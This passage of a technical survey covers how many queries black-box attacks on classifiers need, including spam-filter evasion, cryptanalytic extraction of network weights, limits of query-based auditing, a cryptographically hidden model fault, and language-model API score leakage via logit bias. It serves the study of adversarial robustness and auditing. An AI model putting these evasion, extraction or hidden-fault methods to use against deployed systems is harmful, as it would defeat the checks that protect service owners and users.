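Halving the error rate raises the bound by only one query. For a two-class model with the same error rates as RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 5.22% on unchanged pictures and 100% under attack, the bound would be three queries. Even for the quadratic network in 500 dimensions, whose estimated error rate is the 10^−20 in the table, the bound is only about 64 queries.

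Setting C to 1 is also generous, because it assumes that no point near the natural pictures has an error probability above the overall error rate. If a single altered picture fools half of the classifiers that training might have produced, Cδ is at least 0.5 and the bound gives no guarantee. Transfer attacks rely on pictures that fool many separately trained models. The theorem is therefore useful only if a classifier retrained on a new sample makes largely unrelated mistakes, which a defender would have to check first.

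### A defence for any classifier

A defender can also add the unpredictability deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, describe a defence that works on top of any existing two-class classifier. Let Δ be the distance between the two classes, meaning the smallest distance between a natural picture of a cat and one of a dog. The defence works as follows:

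1. It divides the space of all inputs into random cells, each at most Δ across, so that no cell contains natural pictures of both classes.
2. When a query arrives, it finds the cell that contains the input.
3. It returns the label that the original classifier gives most often to natural pictures in that cell.

A cell gets the wrong label only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of the natural pictures in it, so the overall error rate at most doubles. Altering a picture can change its label only by moving it into another cell. A change of size ε does this with probability at most about √d · ε / Δ, and the attacker doesn't know where the cell walls are.

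If the defence redraws the cells after every query, the replies say nothing about the next set of cells. Each attempt then has the same small chance of success, however many came before, though an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get lucky. If the defence keeps the same cells for k queries, the bound on the attacker's chance is k times higher. Restated as a query complexity, the guarantee is of order

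Δ / (√d · ε).

Under this bound, which isn't logarithmic, doubling the guaranteed number of queries halves the perturbation covered. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so a guarantee of 1,000 queries covers perturbations of at most roughly 1/388,000 of the distance between the classes, ignoring constant factors.

Up to constants, the distance guaranteed against 1,000 queries is less than the smallest change anyone can make to an ordinary picture file. Two pictures of this size can differ by at most 388 in the ℓ2 norm, the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one. Even if the two classes were that far apart, the guarantee for 1,000 queries would cover a distance of only 0.001, while changing one colour value in one pixel by a single level is a distance of about 0.004. The defence therefore can't guarantee more than 255 queries against that change, again up to constants,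 and it guarantees far fewer for realistic classes, which are much closer together.

The defence would also need a lot of data, because the vote requires unlabelled natural pictures from each cell that matters, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with d. Głuch and Urbanke suggest voting over random points in the cell instead. This needs no extra data, but its guarantee holds only if random points and natural pictures produce the same majority, and Głuch and Urbanke don't prove that they do.

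### How far the bounds are from real budgets

The best label-only attacks on ImageNet classifiers take hundreds of queries for a typical picture, and Rossi describes a limit of 1,000 as very low. The proven lower bounds are much smaller. An error rate of 10^−20 guarantees that an attacker needs at least 64 queries, which would cost about 15 cents at the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018. A limit of 1,000 queries may well stop some attackers, but none of these theorems proves that it will.

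Attackers with score access sometimes need very few queries in practice too. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), the most successful attack on a handwritten-digit classifier averaged 11 queries per image under the ℓ∞ norm and had a failure rate of 0.00 over 1,000 images. The bounds above all assume yes-or-no answers, so they don't apply to an attacker who sees scores.

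The measured query counts are also usually for attacking one picture, while most of the theory concerns finding a rule that works on every picture. Such a rule is far more useful to an attacker than one adversarial example, so finding it should take more queries, yet the number proven necessary is smaller than the number measured for one picture. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers query altered versions of one picture, and a limit of 1,000 queries per picture is meant to stop them. Of the bounds above, only the one for the randomised defence applies to such attacks, and at 1,000 queries it covers only changes smaller than a single level in one colour value.

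The counting argument itself would allow much larger bounds. The bound can't exceed the number of bits hidden from the attacker, but the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 contain up to 1.2 billion bits. It is hard to show that p is small for a real network, because this means ruling out every possible perturbation rule. Głuch and Urbanke did so only for data simple enough to analyse by hand. They suggest that an efficient defence that needs only black-box access to the original classifier and has a query complexity exponential in d would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness.

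Later work hasn't supplied such a bound. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) extends the counting argument to services that return one of M possible replies, replacing 2^q with M^q, but applies it only to what the paper calls a stylised model. For attacks on language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a minimum number of queries that depends on how much information each reply reveals. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) also prove lower bounds, but on the number of queries a defender needs to train a robust model.

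## When a modest number of queries is provably enough

Theorists have proved upper bounds as well as lower bounds. An upper bound is a number of queries within which some attack always succeeds. The earliest work on this problem was about spam filters, and it showed that an attacker needs only a modest number of queries when the classifier is simple enough.

### The cheapest message that gets through

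Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider a spammer who opens an account behind a filter, sends messages to it and sees which ones arrive. Each message is a label-only query, which theorists call a membership query. The spammer has an ideal message xᴬ that the filter blocks, and an ordinary message that it passes. Changing the ideal message makes it less effective, so every other message x has a cost

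a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where xᵢ is a feature of the message, such as the presence of a word, and aᵢ is the price of changing it. If every aᵢ is 1, this is the ℓ1 distance from the ideal message. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes. If the cost is the distance from an original picture, an adversarial example exists exactly when the MAC is within the perturbation bound.

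Finding the lowest-cost passing message may take too many queries, so the spammer accepts any passing message that costs at most (1 + ε) times the MAC. Here ε sets the allowed excess cost and is unrelated to the perturbation bound. Lowd and Meek ask when the spammer can find such a message with a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

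For some filters, a modest number of queries isn't enough. Suppose a filter blocks every message except two, and the spammer knows only the one that suits them less. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and the spammer can find the better one only by guessing.

### Straight boundaries

A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. With two features, its boundary is a straight line. The spammer can find a point on this line by binary search between a blocked message and a passing one. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries locate the point to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Two such points determine the line, so 20 queries are enough to approximate it.

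With d features, d points determine the boundary, and finding them takes about 10d queries. That is 30,720 queries for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and 1.5 million for one the size of an ImageNet picture. The points should be well spread out, since small errors in points that lie close together can tilt the estimated boundary a lot.

Lowd and Meek's own method measures the weights one at a time. Starting from the blocked message, the spammer changes one feature at a time to match the passing message until the reply changes. This takes at most n queries, and the last feature changed is one that matters. The spammer then uses a binary search on that feature to bring the message up to the boundary. From there, the spammer changes each of the other features separately and measures how far it has to move to change the reply, since a feature with twice the weight needs to move only half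 as far.

The lowest-cost change then alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since achieving the same reduction with any other feature would cost more. The spammer can also reuse the weights to disguise later messages without more queries.

This doesn't work if features are words that are either present or absent, because there are no values in between to search. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. But if every word change counts equally, the spammer can still get within twice the MAC. Starting from the passing message, the spammer undoes unnecessary changes and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes. If there were a passing message with fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would help more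 than some pair of the current ones, so the spammer could make another replacement.

They tested an optimised version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguised messages had a somewhat higher adversarial cost. At least half of the attacks ended within 17% of the MAC, and none was more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a word that mattered, which made up 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other.

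### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends these results to any classifier with one convex side. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An anomaly detector that passes everything within a sphere around normal traffic has a convex passing side. The quadratic networks that Głuch and Urbanke studied also qualify, because the inside of an ellipsoid is convex.

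Suppose the set of blocked messages is convex. The messages within ℓ1 distance C of the ideal message form a diamond. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes one feature by C, up or down. The attacker queries every corner. If the filter blocks them all, convexity implies that it blocks the whole diamond, so the MAC is at least C. If the filter passes one, the MAC is at most C, and the attacker already has a passing message at that distance. A binary search on C then approximates the MAC.

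With L steps, this takes at most 2DL queries. If the attacker initially knows the MAC to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to get within 1% of it, ten steps are enough, or 61,440 queries for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A refined version searches several steps along one direction before checking the others, and needs on the order of L + √L·D queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm, there is some classifier of this kind that requires at least D or L queries, whichever is larger.

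The attacker succeeds without locating most of the boundary. The number of queries needed to reconstruct an arbitrary convex region can grow exponentially with D, but the attacker only needs to know how large a diamond fits inside the region.

If the passing side is convex instead, the passing message closest to the attacker's original may lie on a face of the diamond, where querying corners would miss it. The attacker therefore samples points from the passing side with a random walk, finds their centre, and cuts away the part of the region that can't contain a closer message. Each cut removes about a third of the volume. The total number of queries is of order D⁵, ignoring logarithms, which is polynomial but comes to about 270 quadrillion when D is 3,072.

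The choice of norm matters too. When the blocked side is convex and cost is the ℓ2 distance, the 2D corners guarantee only the largest sphere that fits inside the diamond, and its radius is C/√D. For a CIFAR-10-sized input, this leaves the attacker up to 55 times above the cheapest change. Getting within a fixed factor 1 + ε can take at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

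At D = 3,072, even getting within a factor of two takes more than 10¹⁹¹ queries. Doing better than a factor of two under the ℓ∞ norm also takes exponentially many queries. If the passing side is convex, the random-walk method still works under both norms.

The exponential bound describes the worst classifier in a very broad family. A blocked region might be a sphere with one slice missing in an unknown direction, and any query that misses the slice gets the same reply as it would from a complete sphere. The set of pictures that a neural network labels "cat" need not be convex, so neither the efficient attack nor the exponential bound necessarily applies to it. Nelson and colleagues point out that real spammers also have to write an email that produces the feature values they want, because they can't send a list of those values directly.

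### Independent features

Another group of results relies on assumptions about the distribution of inputs rather than about the boundary. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, assume a product distribution, in which each of an input's n values is drawn independently. They measure a change by Hamming distance, the number of values the attacker alters, however large each alteration is. The attacker can query the classifier, look up the correct label of any input and draw fresh inputs from the distribution.

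The attacker goes through the input's n values one at a time. At each one, it keeps everything decided so far, redraws the rest at random many times, and estimates the probability that the classifier gets the result wrong. If some new value would raise this probability by about 1/√n, the attacker uses it. The attacker also replaces a value that would lower the probability. After the last value, nothing random is left, so the probability is either 0 or 1. Each large increase brings it closer to 1, while the small changes from unaltered values mostly cancel out, so altering on the order of √n values is usually enough.

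If the classifier's ordinary error rate is μ, the attacker can raise it to ρ by altering an average of at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

values. This is useful only if μ is well above 1/√n, since otherwise the formula allows the attacker to replace the whole input.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, remove this restriction by looking at ratios. Their attacker alters a value if this multiplies the probability of an error by at least e^λ. The logarithm of the probability has to rise by ln(1/μ) in total. Each alteration contributes at least λ, and each unaltered value loses at most λ²/2 on average, so

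λ · (expected alterations) ≤ ln(1/μ) + nλ²/2.

With the best choice of λ, an idealised attacker who knows every probability exactly makes at most √(2n · ln(1/μ)) alterations. The full theorem covers an attacker who estimates the probabilities, and its bound has the same form up to a constant for any error rate down to a fixed power of 1/n.

| Input values | Error rate before the attack | Values altered, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (99% success) | Values altered, Etesami and colleagues (idealised) |
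|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 5% | No useful guarantee | 136 |
| 150,528 | 5% | About 35,700 | About 950 |
| 150,528 | One in a million | No useful guarantee | About 2,040 |

The number of queries is also polynomial, though not small. Estimating a probability to within 1/√n takes on the order of n random inputs, and the attacker has to do this for each of the n values. For 3,072 values, that is around nine million queries, not counting those needed to compare alternatives for each value.

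The attacker also has to query inputs far from the original. Etesami and colleagues prove that an attacker can need exponentially many queries if it queries only inputs within the distance allowed for the final answer, or if it chooses all its queries in advance.

Real pictures don't satisfy the theorem's main assumption, that pixels are independent, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Hamming distance also lets the attacker turn a black pixel white, which a bound of 8/255 on every value forbids. Etesami and colleagues extend their result to Gaussian inputs under the ℓ1 norm, but say it doesn't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice. The theorem also doesn't cover the signature scheme of Garg and colleagues, because each signature depends on its picture.

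### Copying the whole network

For some small networks, an attacker can recover all the weights, which gives them white-box access and lets them attack any number of pictures without another query. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore a linear function of its input, except at creases where a neuron switches on or off.

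The attacker can use these creases to measure the weights. At a point X on a crease made by a first-layer neuron with weights w,

[f(X + hΔ) + f(X − hΔ) − 2f(X)] / h = g · |w · Δ|,

where Δ is a direction, h is a small step and g is a constant for that point. Away from any crease, the left side is zero. If Δ changes just one input value, the result is proportional to the size of the weight on that value. Changing two values together shows whether their weights have the same sign. After a separate test for the neuron's overall sign, the attacker can compute the first layer on their own machine and repeat the process on the next one.

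Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this attack in 2020 for networks of any depth, but their attacker had to know the number of layers and the width of each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, dropped this requirement. Their attacker tries widths of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a guess that is too high shows up as extra zeros in the next layer's weights. They recovered every network they tested, including these:

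| Layer widths, from input to output | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,151 | 281,000 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,081 | 562,000 |
| 40-50-60-10 | 5,720 | 5.9 million |
| 784-64-64-10 | 55,050 | 8.4 million |

The last network classifies handwritten digits, and extracting it took 44 minutes. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the queries would have cost about $20,000.

These attacks need the network's raw numerical outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first attack that in theory does the same with labels alone, though one step took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this to polynomial time and recovered about a million parameters of a CIFAR-10 network, but its demonstration used the network's internal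 values for some steps. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) then found neurons in trained networks that are almost always on. Switching them off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, so the paper proposed a way to recover these neurons while they stay on.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) were the first to fully extract trained deep networks using only labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. For each six-layer network, the attacker collected 400,000 points where a neuron's crease meets the boundary between two labels, and each point takes many queries to locate and measure.

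Commercial image classifiers are much harder targets. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker can input any real numbers and that the network computes with high precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, which rules out the larger 16-bit convolutional models that the paper studies. Attackers have used a different method on commercial language models, but it recovers only the last layer.

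### How the upper and lower bounds fit together

These attacks are consistent with the lower bounds, most of which are themselves polynomial. For example, Głuch and Urbanke's bound for a patch of errors on a sphere is of order d, and reconstructing a linear classifier takes about 10d queries.

Nelson and colleagues' lower bound of D queries is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10-sized input, well above a limit of 1,000. But it applies to the hardest classifier in the family and to an attacker who wants close to the smallest change that works. Attackers of image classifiers rarely need a change that small, since the usual perturbation bounds allow changes well above the minimum needed to fool an undefended classifier.

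Extraction also limits what future lower bounds could show. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that polynomially many queries are enough to approximate any ReLU network with one hidden layer, with accuracy measured on Gaussian inputs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) proves exact recovery for such networks under mild assumptions, and for many networks with two hidden layers. If a network returns exact scores and Daniely and Granot's method can recover it, an attacker with unlimited computing power could find all its adversarial examples on the copy, so the network can't have the exponential query complexity that Głuch and Urbanke hoped for.

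A limit of 1,000 queries per picture wouldn't prevent extraction, since the attacker's queries aren't variations on any one picture. A limit of one million queries in total would have stopped Shen and colleagues' attack on the digit classifier, though someone may find an attack that needs fewer.

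## What an auditor can certify from queries alone

To measure a model's adversarial risk, an auditor has to determine how many inputs have adversarial examples, which means being sure that the others have none, whereas an attacker only has to find one. A company that buys access to a classifier has this problem if it can't see the weights and doesn't want to rely on the supplier's tests. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner define the auditor's task in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* and show that, even for very simple classifiers, it can take anywhere from five queries per input to infinitely many.

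### The auditor's task

An auditor can easily estimate the ordinary error rate by querying random inputs whose correct labels they know and counting the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 inputs are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of how the classifier works.

Adversarial risk is harder to certify. One query shows whether the classifier gets an input wrong, but an input also counts toward adversarial risk if it lies in the classifier's margin, meaning that some point within the perturbation bound gets a different label. Each query checks only one point within that bound.

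Ashtiani and colleagues call a class of classifiers certifiable if some auditing method achieves

P[|estimate − AR(f, r)| < τ] ≥ 1 − δ

for every classifier f in the class and every distribution of inputs. Here r is the perturbation bound, τ is the error the auditor will accept and δ is the chance of a larger one. The auditor knows the class but not f, and sees only labels. The numbers of random inputs and queries may depend on τ and δ but not on f or the distribution, so the auditor can fix both before starting.

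### Corners and circles

Suppose inputs are points in the plane, and the auditor knows that a straight line separates the two labels but not where it runs. Under the ℓ1 norm with a bound of 1, the allowed changes to an input form a diamond, with corners one unit above, below, left and right of it. As in Nelson and colleagues' attack on convex regions, the auditor only has to check the corners. If all four get the same label, so does the whole diamond. Any corner labeled differently from the input is an adversarial example. Five queries per input are therefore enough, one for the input and four for the corners, so an audit of 738 inputs takes 3,690 queries.

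Under the ℓ2 norm, the allowed changes form a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough to certify that the line misses it. The line may cut off a thin sliver of the disc between two neighbouring queried points on the edge, and the auditor then gets the same replies as if the line just missed the disc.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that choosing each query in light of earlier replies doesn't help an auditor who doesn't use randomness. They leave the randomized case open. In their proof, the distribution consists of a single input, so the adversarial risk is either 0 or 1. They answer each query so that the replies so far fit some lines that cut the disc and some that miss it. Any conclusion the auditor draws is therefore wrong for at least one of these lines.

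The difficulty comes from lines that almost touch the disc, since a finite number of queries would settle any case where the line clearly cuts or clearly misses it. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore also define tolerant certification, which uses a second, slightly larger radius of 1 + γ. The estimate may fall anywhere between the adversarial risks at radius 1 and radius 1 + γ, give or take τ.

The auditor can now query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. If every corner has the same label as the input, so does the whole inner disc. If one has a different label, there is an adversarial example within the larger radius. A polygon with k corners on the outer circle fits if

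(1 + γ) · cos(π/k) ≥ 1.

For γ = 0.01, this takes 23 corners, so an audit of 738 inputs takes 17,712 queries. For γ = 0.0001, it takes only 223 corners, because the number grows with 1/√γ.

These counts are for two dimensions. With D input values, the diamond has 2D corners, or 6,144 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the shape that replaces the polygon needs more than 10^2,600 corners at γ = 0.01. But if the auditor knows that the boundary is flat, they don't need to check corners. As with Lowd and Meek's spam filters, about 10D queries locate enough points on the boundary to approximate all of it, and the auditor can then calculate each input's distance from it. The whole audit takes 30,720 queries, compared with about 4.5 million to check the diamond around each of 738 inputs. Neither method would certify an image classifier, because its boundary isn't flat.

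### A single bad point

Tolerance doesn't always help. For example, a classifier might return "dog" for exactly one input and "cat" for all others. After any finite number of queries that all return "cat", the "dog" input may still be inside the smaller disc or outside the larger one, so the auditor can't tell whether the input at the centre is safe.

Learning theorists would call this class extremely simple because its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way, is only 1. A class can therefore be easy to learn from examples but impossible to audit.

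An ordinary digital picture has a finite number of allowed variants, so an auditor could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many.

### Witness sets

Ashtiani and colleagues explain these differences with witness sets. A witness set for an input is a set of points whose labels show, for every classifier in the class, whether the input is in the margin. The four corners of the diamond and the input itself are a witness set for straight-line classifiers.

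They also give a condition under which a finite witness set exists. Each classifier in the class may give part of the disc or diamond a different label from the input's. Such a part is minimal if it contains no smaller part that another classifier in the class would single out. If there are finitely many minimal parts, the auditor can query one point in each, because every larger part contains a minimal one. The diamond's minimal parts are its four corners. The disc has infinitely many, because a line can touch it at any point on its edge. With single-point classifiers, every point in the disc is a minimal part.

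An attack can also supply a witness set if it uses a fixed list of queries and always finds an adversarial example where one exists. If such an attack fails, the auditor knows the input is safe. Square Attack and HopSkipJump don't meet this standard because they can miss adversarial examples.

### What a perfect attacker would imply

An attacker who never misses would also make it easier to train robust models. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

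- The attacker finds an adversarial example for every given input that has one, queries only points within the perturbation bound, and uses at most a fixed number of queries per input.
- Some classifier in the class has no adversarial risk at all.
- The class is properly compressible. This means that a small part of any labelled sample is enough to reconstruct a classifier from the class that agrees with the whole sample.

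A learner can then get the adversarial risk below τ with on the order of t · log²(t) training examples, where t is the VC dimension divided by τ². The best previous general bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

The proof adds the attacker's queries, with their labels, to the training sample. If two classifiers in the class agree on this larger sample, the attacker gets the same replies from both and succeeds on the same inputs, so both classifiers have the same adversarial risk on the original sample. The learner only has to fit the larger sample in the ordinary way, and that sample is only a constant factor larger than the original.

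The result also implies that if a class meets the other two conditions but needs far more training examples than this, no such attacker exists for it. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may therefore matter less when attackers have limited queries. But this protection is weak, because it doesn't rule out an attacker who fails on 1% of inputs or who needs more queries as the number of inputs grows. It also doesn't cover attackers who query points outside the perturbation bound, as HopSkipJump does from its first query.

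### When a small change can alter the correct label

So far, the auditor has assumed that every point within the perturbation bound should have the same label as the original input. This is reasonable for telling boats from dogs, but some handwritten digits could easily be turned into an eight, as Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, points out. The alternative is to compare the classifier's output with the correct label of the altered input, but then someone has to find out what that label is.

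*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that can ask for the correct labels of points near the training data. These labels follow a conjunction, a rule such as "spam if features 3 and 7 are present and feature 12 is absent". Inputs are random lists of n yes-or-no features, and the attacker can flip up to ρ of them, where ρ is at least 2 and at most n/4. Even with 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, every learner has an expected adversarial risk of at least 15/256, or about 6%, on some conjunctions. If the attacker can flip 20 features, this bound holds even with about a million examples and 524,288 queries.

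The proof uses rules with 2ρ conditions. When ρ is 20, a random input meets all 40 conditions about once in a trillion, so nearly every reply is "no", and each "no" rules out only a tiny share of the possible rules. But a random input meets about half the conditions, so an attacker who can flip 20 features can often turn it into one that meets them all. A learner who doesn't know the rule will get that input wrong. The same bound applies to any class that includes conjunctions, such as linear classifiers on yes-or-no features.

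A local equivalence query removes the problem by returning a more informative reply. The learner submits a complete classifier and is told whether it is correct everywhere within ρ flips of a training example. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample. With 80 features, about 9,250 examples and 9,410 of these queries are enough to get the adversarial risk below 1% with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution of inputs. The reply has to cover everything the attacker can reach. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if it covers even one flip less, then for some distributions no number of queries is enough. However, each reply gives the learner what an auditor is trying to establish, so whoever answers the queries still has to do the difficult search.

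### Faults that rarely show up

An auditor can also give up on certainty and sample at random. Suppose a model behaves badly on a share ε of random inputs (ε isn't the perturbation bound here). The chance that m random queries all miss the fault is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To find the fault with probability 1 − η, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* therefore gives the number of queries as

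m = ln(1/η) / ε.

An auditor needs about 30,000 random queries for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in 10,000, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance. If the auditor finds no fault in 30,000 random queries, they can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects fewer than one input in 10,000.

Choosing queries more carefully may find a particular fault sooner, but it doesn't help in the worst case. If the bad inputs are scattered at random, every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, so the chance of finding any in m queries is at most mε. With 1,000 queries and ε = 0.0001, the chance is at most 10%.

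A fault this rare may not matter if customers' inputs resemble the auditor's. It can be dangerous if they don't, as when a self-driving car tested on little snow is sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. Suppose a model fails on exactly one kind of input, which makes up one in 10,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in real use. By the paper's bound, any estimate of the failure rate in real use from 1,000 random test queries has an average error of at least 11 percentage points, either for this model or for a safe one that the auditor can't tell apart from it.

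Someone can also hide a fault on purpose. In one construction, each input has two parts. The model misbehaves only if a secret function maps the second part to the first. Anyone with the key to this function can add a matching second part to any first part, so every input in real use can trigger the fault. An auditor with realistic computing power can't find a matching pair, assuming standard cryptography holds and the auditor can't compute the function. These are worst-case constructions, and the paper doesn't argue that ordinary training produces them.

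An attacker creates a similar gap between testing and use by choosing an input that random sampling would almost never reach. Even if 30,000 randomly altered versions of a cat picture all get the label "cat", an attacker may still find another that doesn't.

### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Random sampling can provide a guarantee against attackers if the auditor certifies a smoothed version of the classifier instead of the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a picture x, g adds random normal noise of standard deviation σ to every value and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy picture.

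Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If the auditor knows only p_A, the runner-up can have at most 1 − p_A, and the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, that is 0.64.

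The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Even for the worst possible f, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, a change of length ‖γ‖ reduces the probability of the original label only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖γ‖/σ), which stays above one half within the radius. The proof holds for any f, including the single-point classifier that no auditor could certify directly. The noise almost never lands on the one bad point, so it doesn't affect g, though the original f remains as vulnerable as before.

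Because f can be a black box, a customer can build g around a supplier's model using label-only access. But p_A can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so the auditor has to query many noisy copies of the input and calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with high confidence. This usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input, according to *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024).

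The number of samples limits the radius even if every noisy copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence, n identical replies show only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius the auditor can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

This is the rare-fault calculation with a changed label as the fault. To certify a radius of 4σ, the auditor has to show that noise changes the label less than about three times in 100,000. At 95% confidence, the rare-fault formula requires about 95,000 samples, close to the 100,000 that *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) takes from Cohen and colleagues.

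At the 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, 100,000 samples cost $240 per picture, so an audit of 738 pictures would cost about $177,000. A supplier that capped queries at 1,000 per picture to deter attackers would also limit an honest auditor to the second row of the table.

Increasing σ gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but f has to classify noisier pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures as correct at a radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that got 67% of unchanged pictures right. At a radius of 3, they certified only 12%, and accuracy on unchanged pictures was 44%. On a 224-pixel picture, a radius of 3 covers a change of just under two colour levels, out of 255, in every value. The ImageNet attacks at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 could change every value by more than 12 levels.

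Later work has reduced the number of samples. Seferis and colleagues found that using ten to a hundred times fewer samples usually makes the certified radius only about 20% smaller. Their approximation for the expected radius is

R ≈ σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − z · √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

where z depends on the confidence level and is 3.09 for 99.9%. If p_A is 0.9, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the radius from 1.27σ to 1.13σ, or by about 11%. The loss is larger for the pictures that f finds easiest. If all the noisy copies get the same label, the radius falls by about 35%, from 3.81σ to 2.46σ.

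An auditor can also stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary confidence limit assumes that the number of samples was fixed in advance, so an auditor who keeps checking it and stops when the answer looks clear will be wrong more often than the stated error rate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the auditor checks. Easy cases then need few samples, but those close to the required radius still need many.

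*Accelerated Smoothing* replaces the sampling with a second neural network, trained to predict how many noisy copies would get each label. This avoids most of the queries once the network is trained, but the statistical guarantee applies to real samples and doesn't cover the network's prediction errors.

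## What each reply gives away: scores, log-probabilities and logit bias

A classifier that returns one of ten labels reveals at most 3.3 bits per reply. Language models return much more, by an amount that depends on the settings customers can use. A limit of 1,000 queries may therefore be strict for one API and loose for another.

### Tokens and their scores

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, so each token in a reply can carry up to 16.6 bits. Before each choice, the model computes a logit zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

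pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Suppose the model is completing the sentence "The picture shows a" and has only three tokens to choose from.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6.0 | 86.5% | −0.15 |
| dog | 4.1 | 12.9% | −2.05 |
| ship | 1.0 | 0.6% | −5.15 |

An API with top-k log-probabilities returns the last column for only the k most likely tokens at each position, so "ship" would be missing with k = 2. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and "dog" is 1.9 below "cat" on either scale. Log-probabilities don't show the logits themselves, because adding 10 to all three logits would leave the other columns unchanged.

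### Recovering hidden scores

Many APIs have also let customers set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to the logits of chosen tokens before applying softmax. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a range of −100 to 100, where −100 practically bans a token and 100 practically forces the model to choose it.

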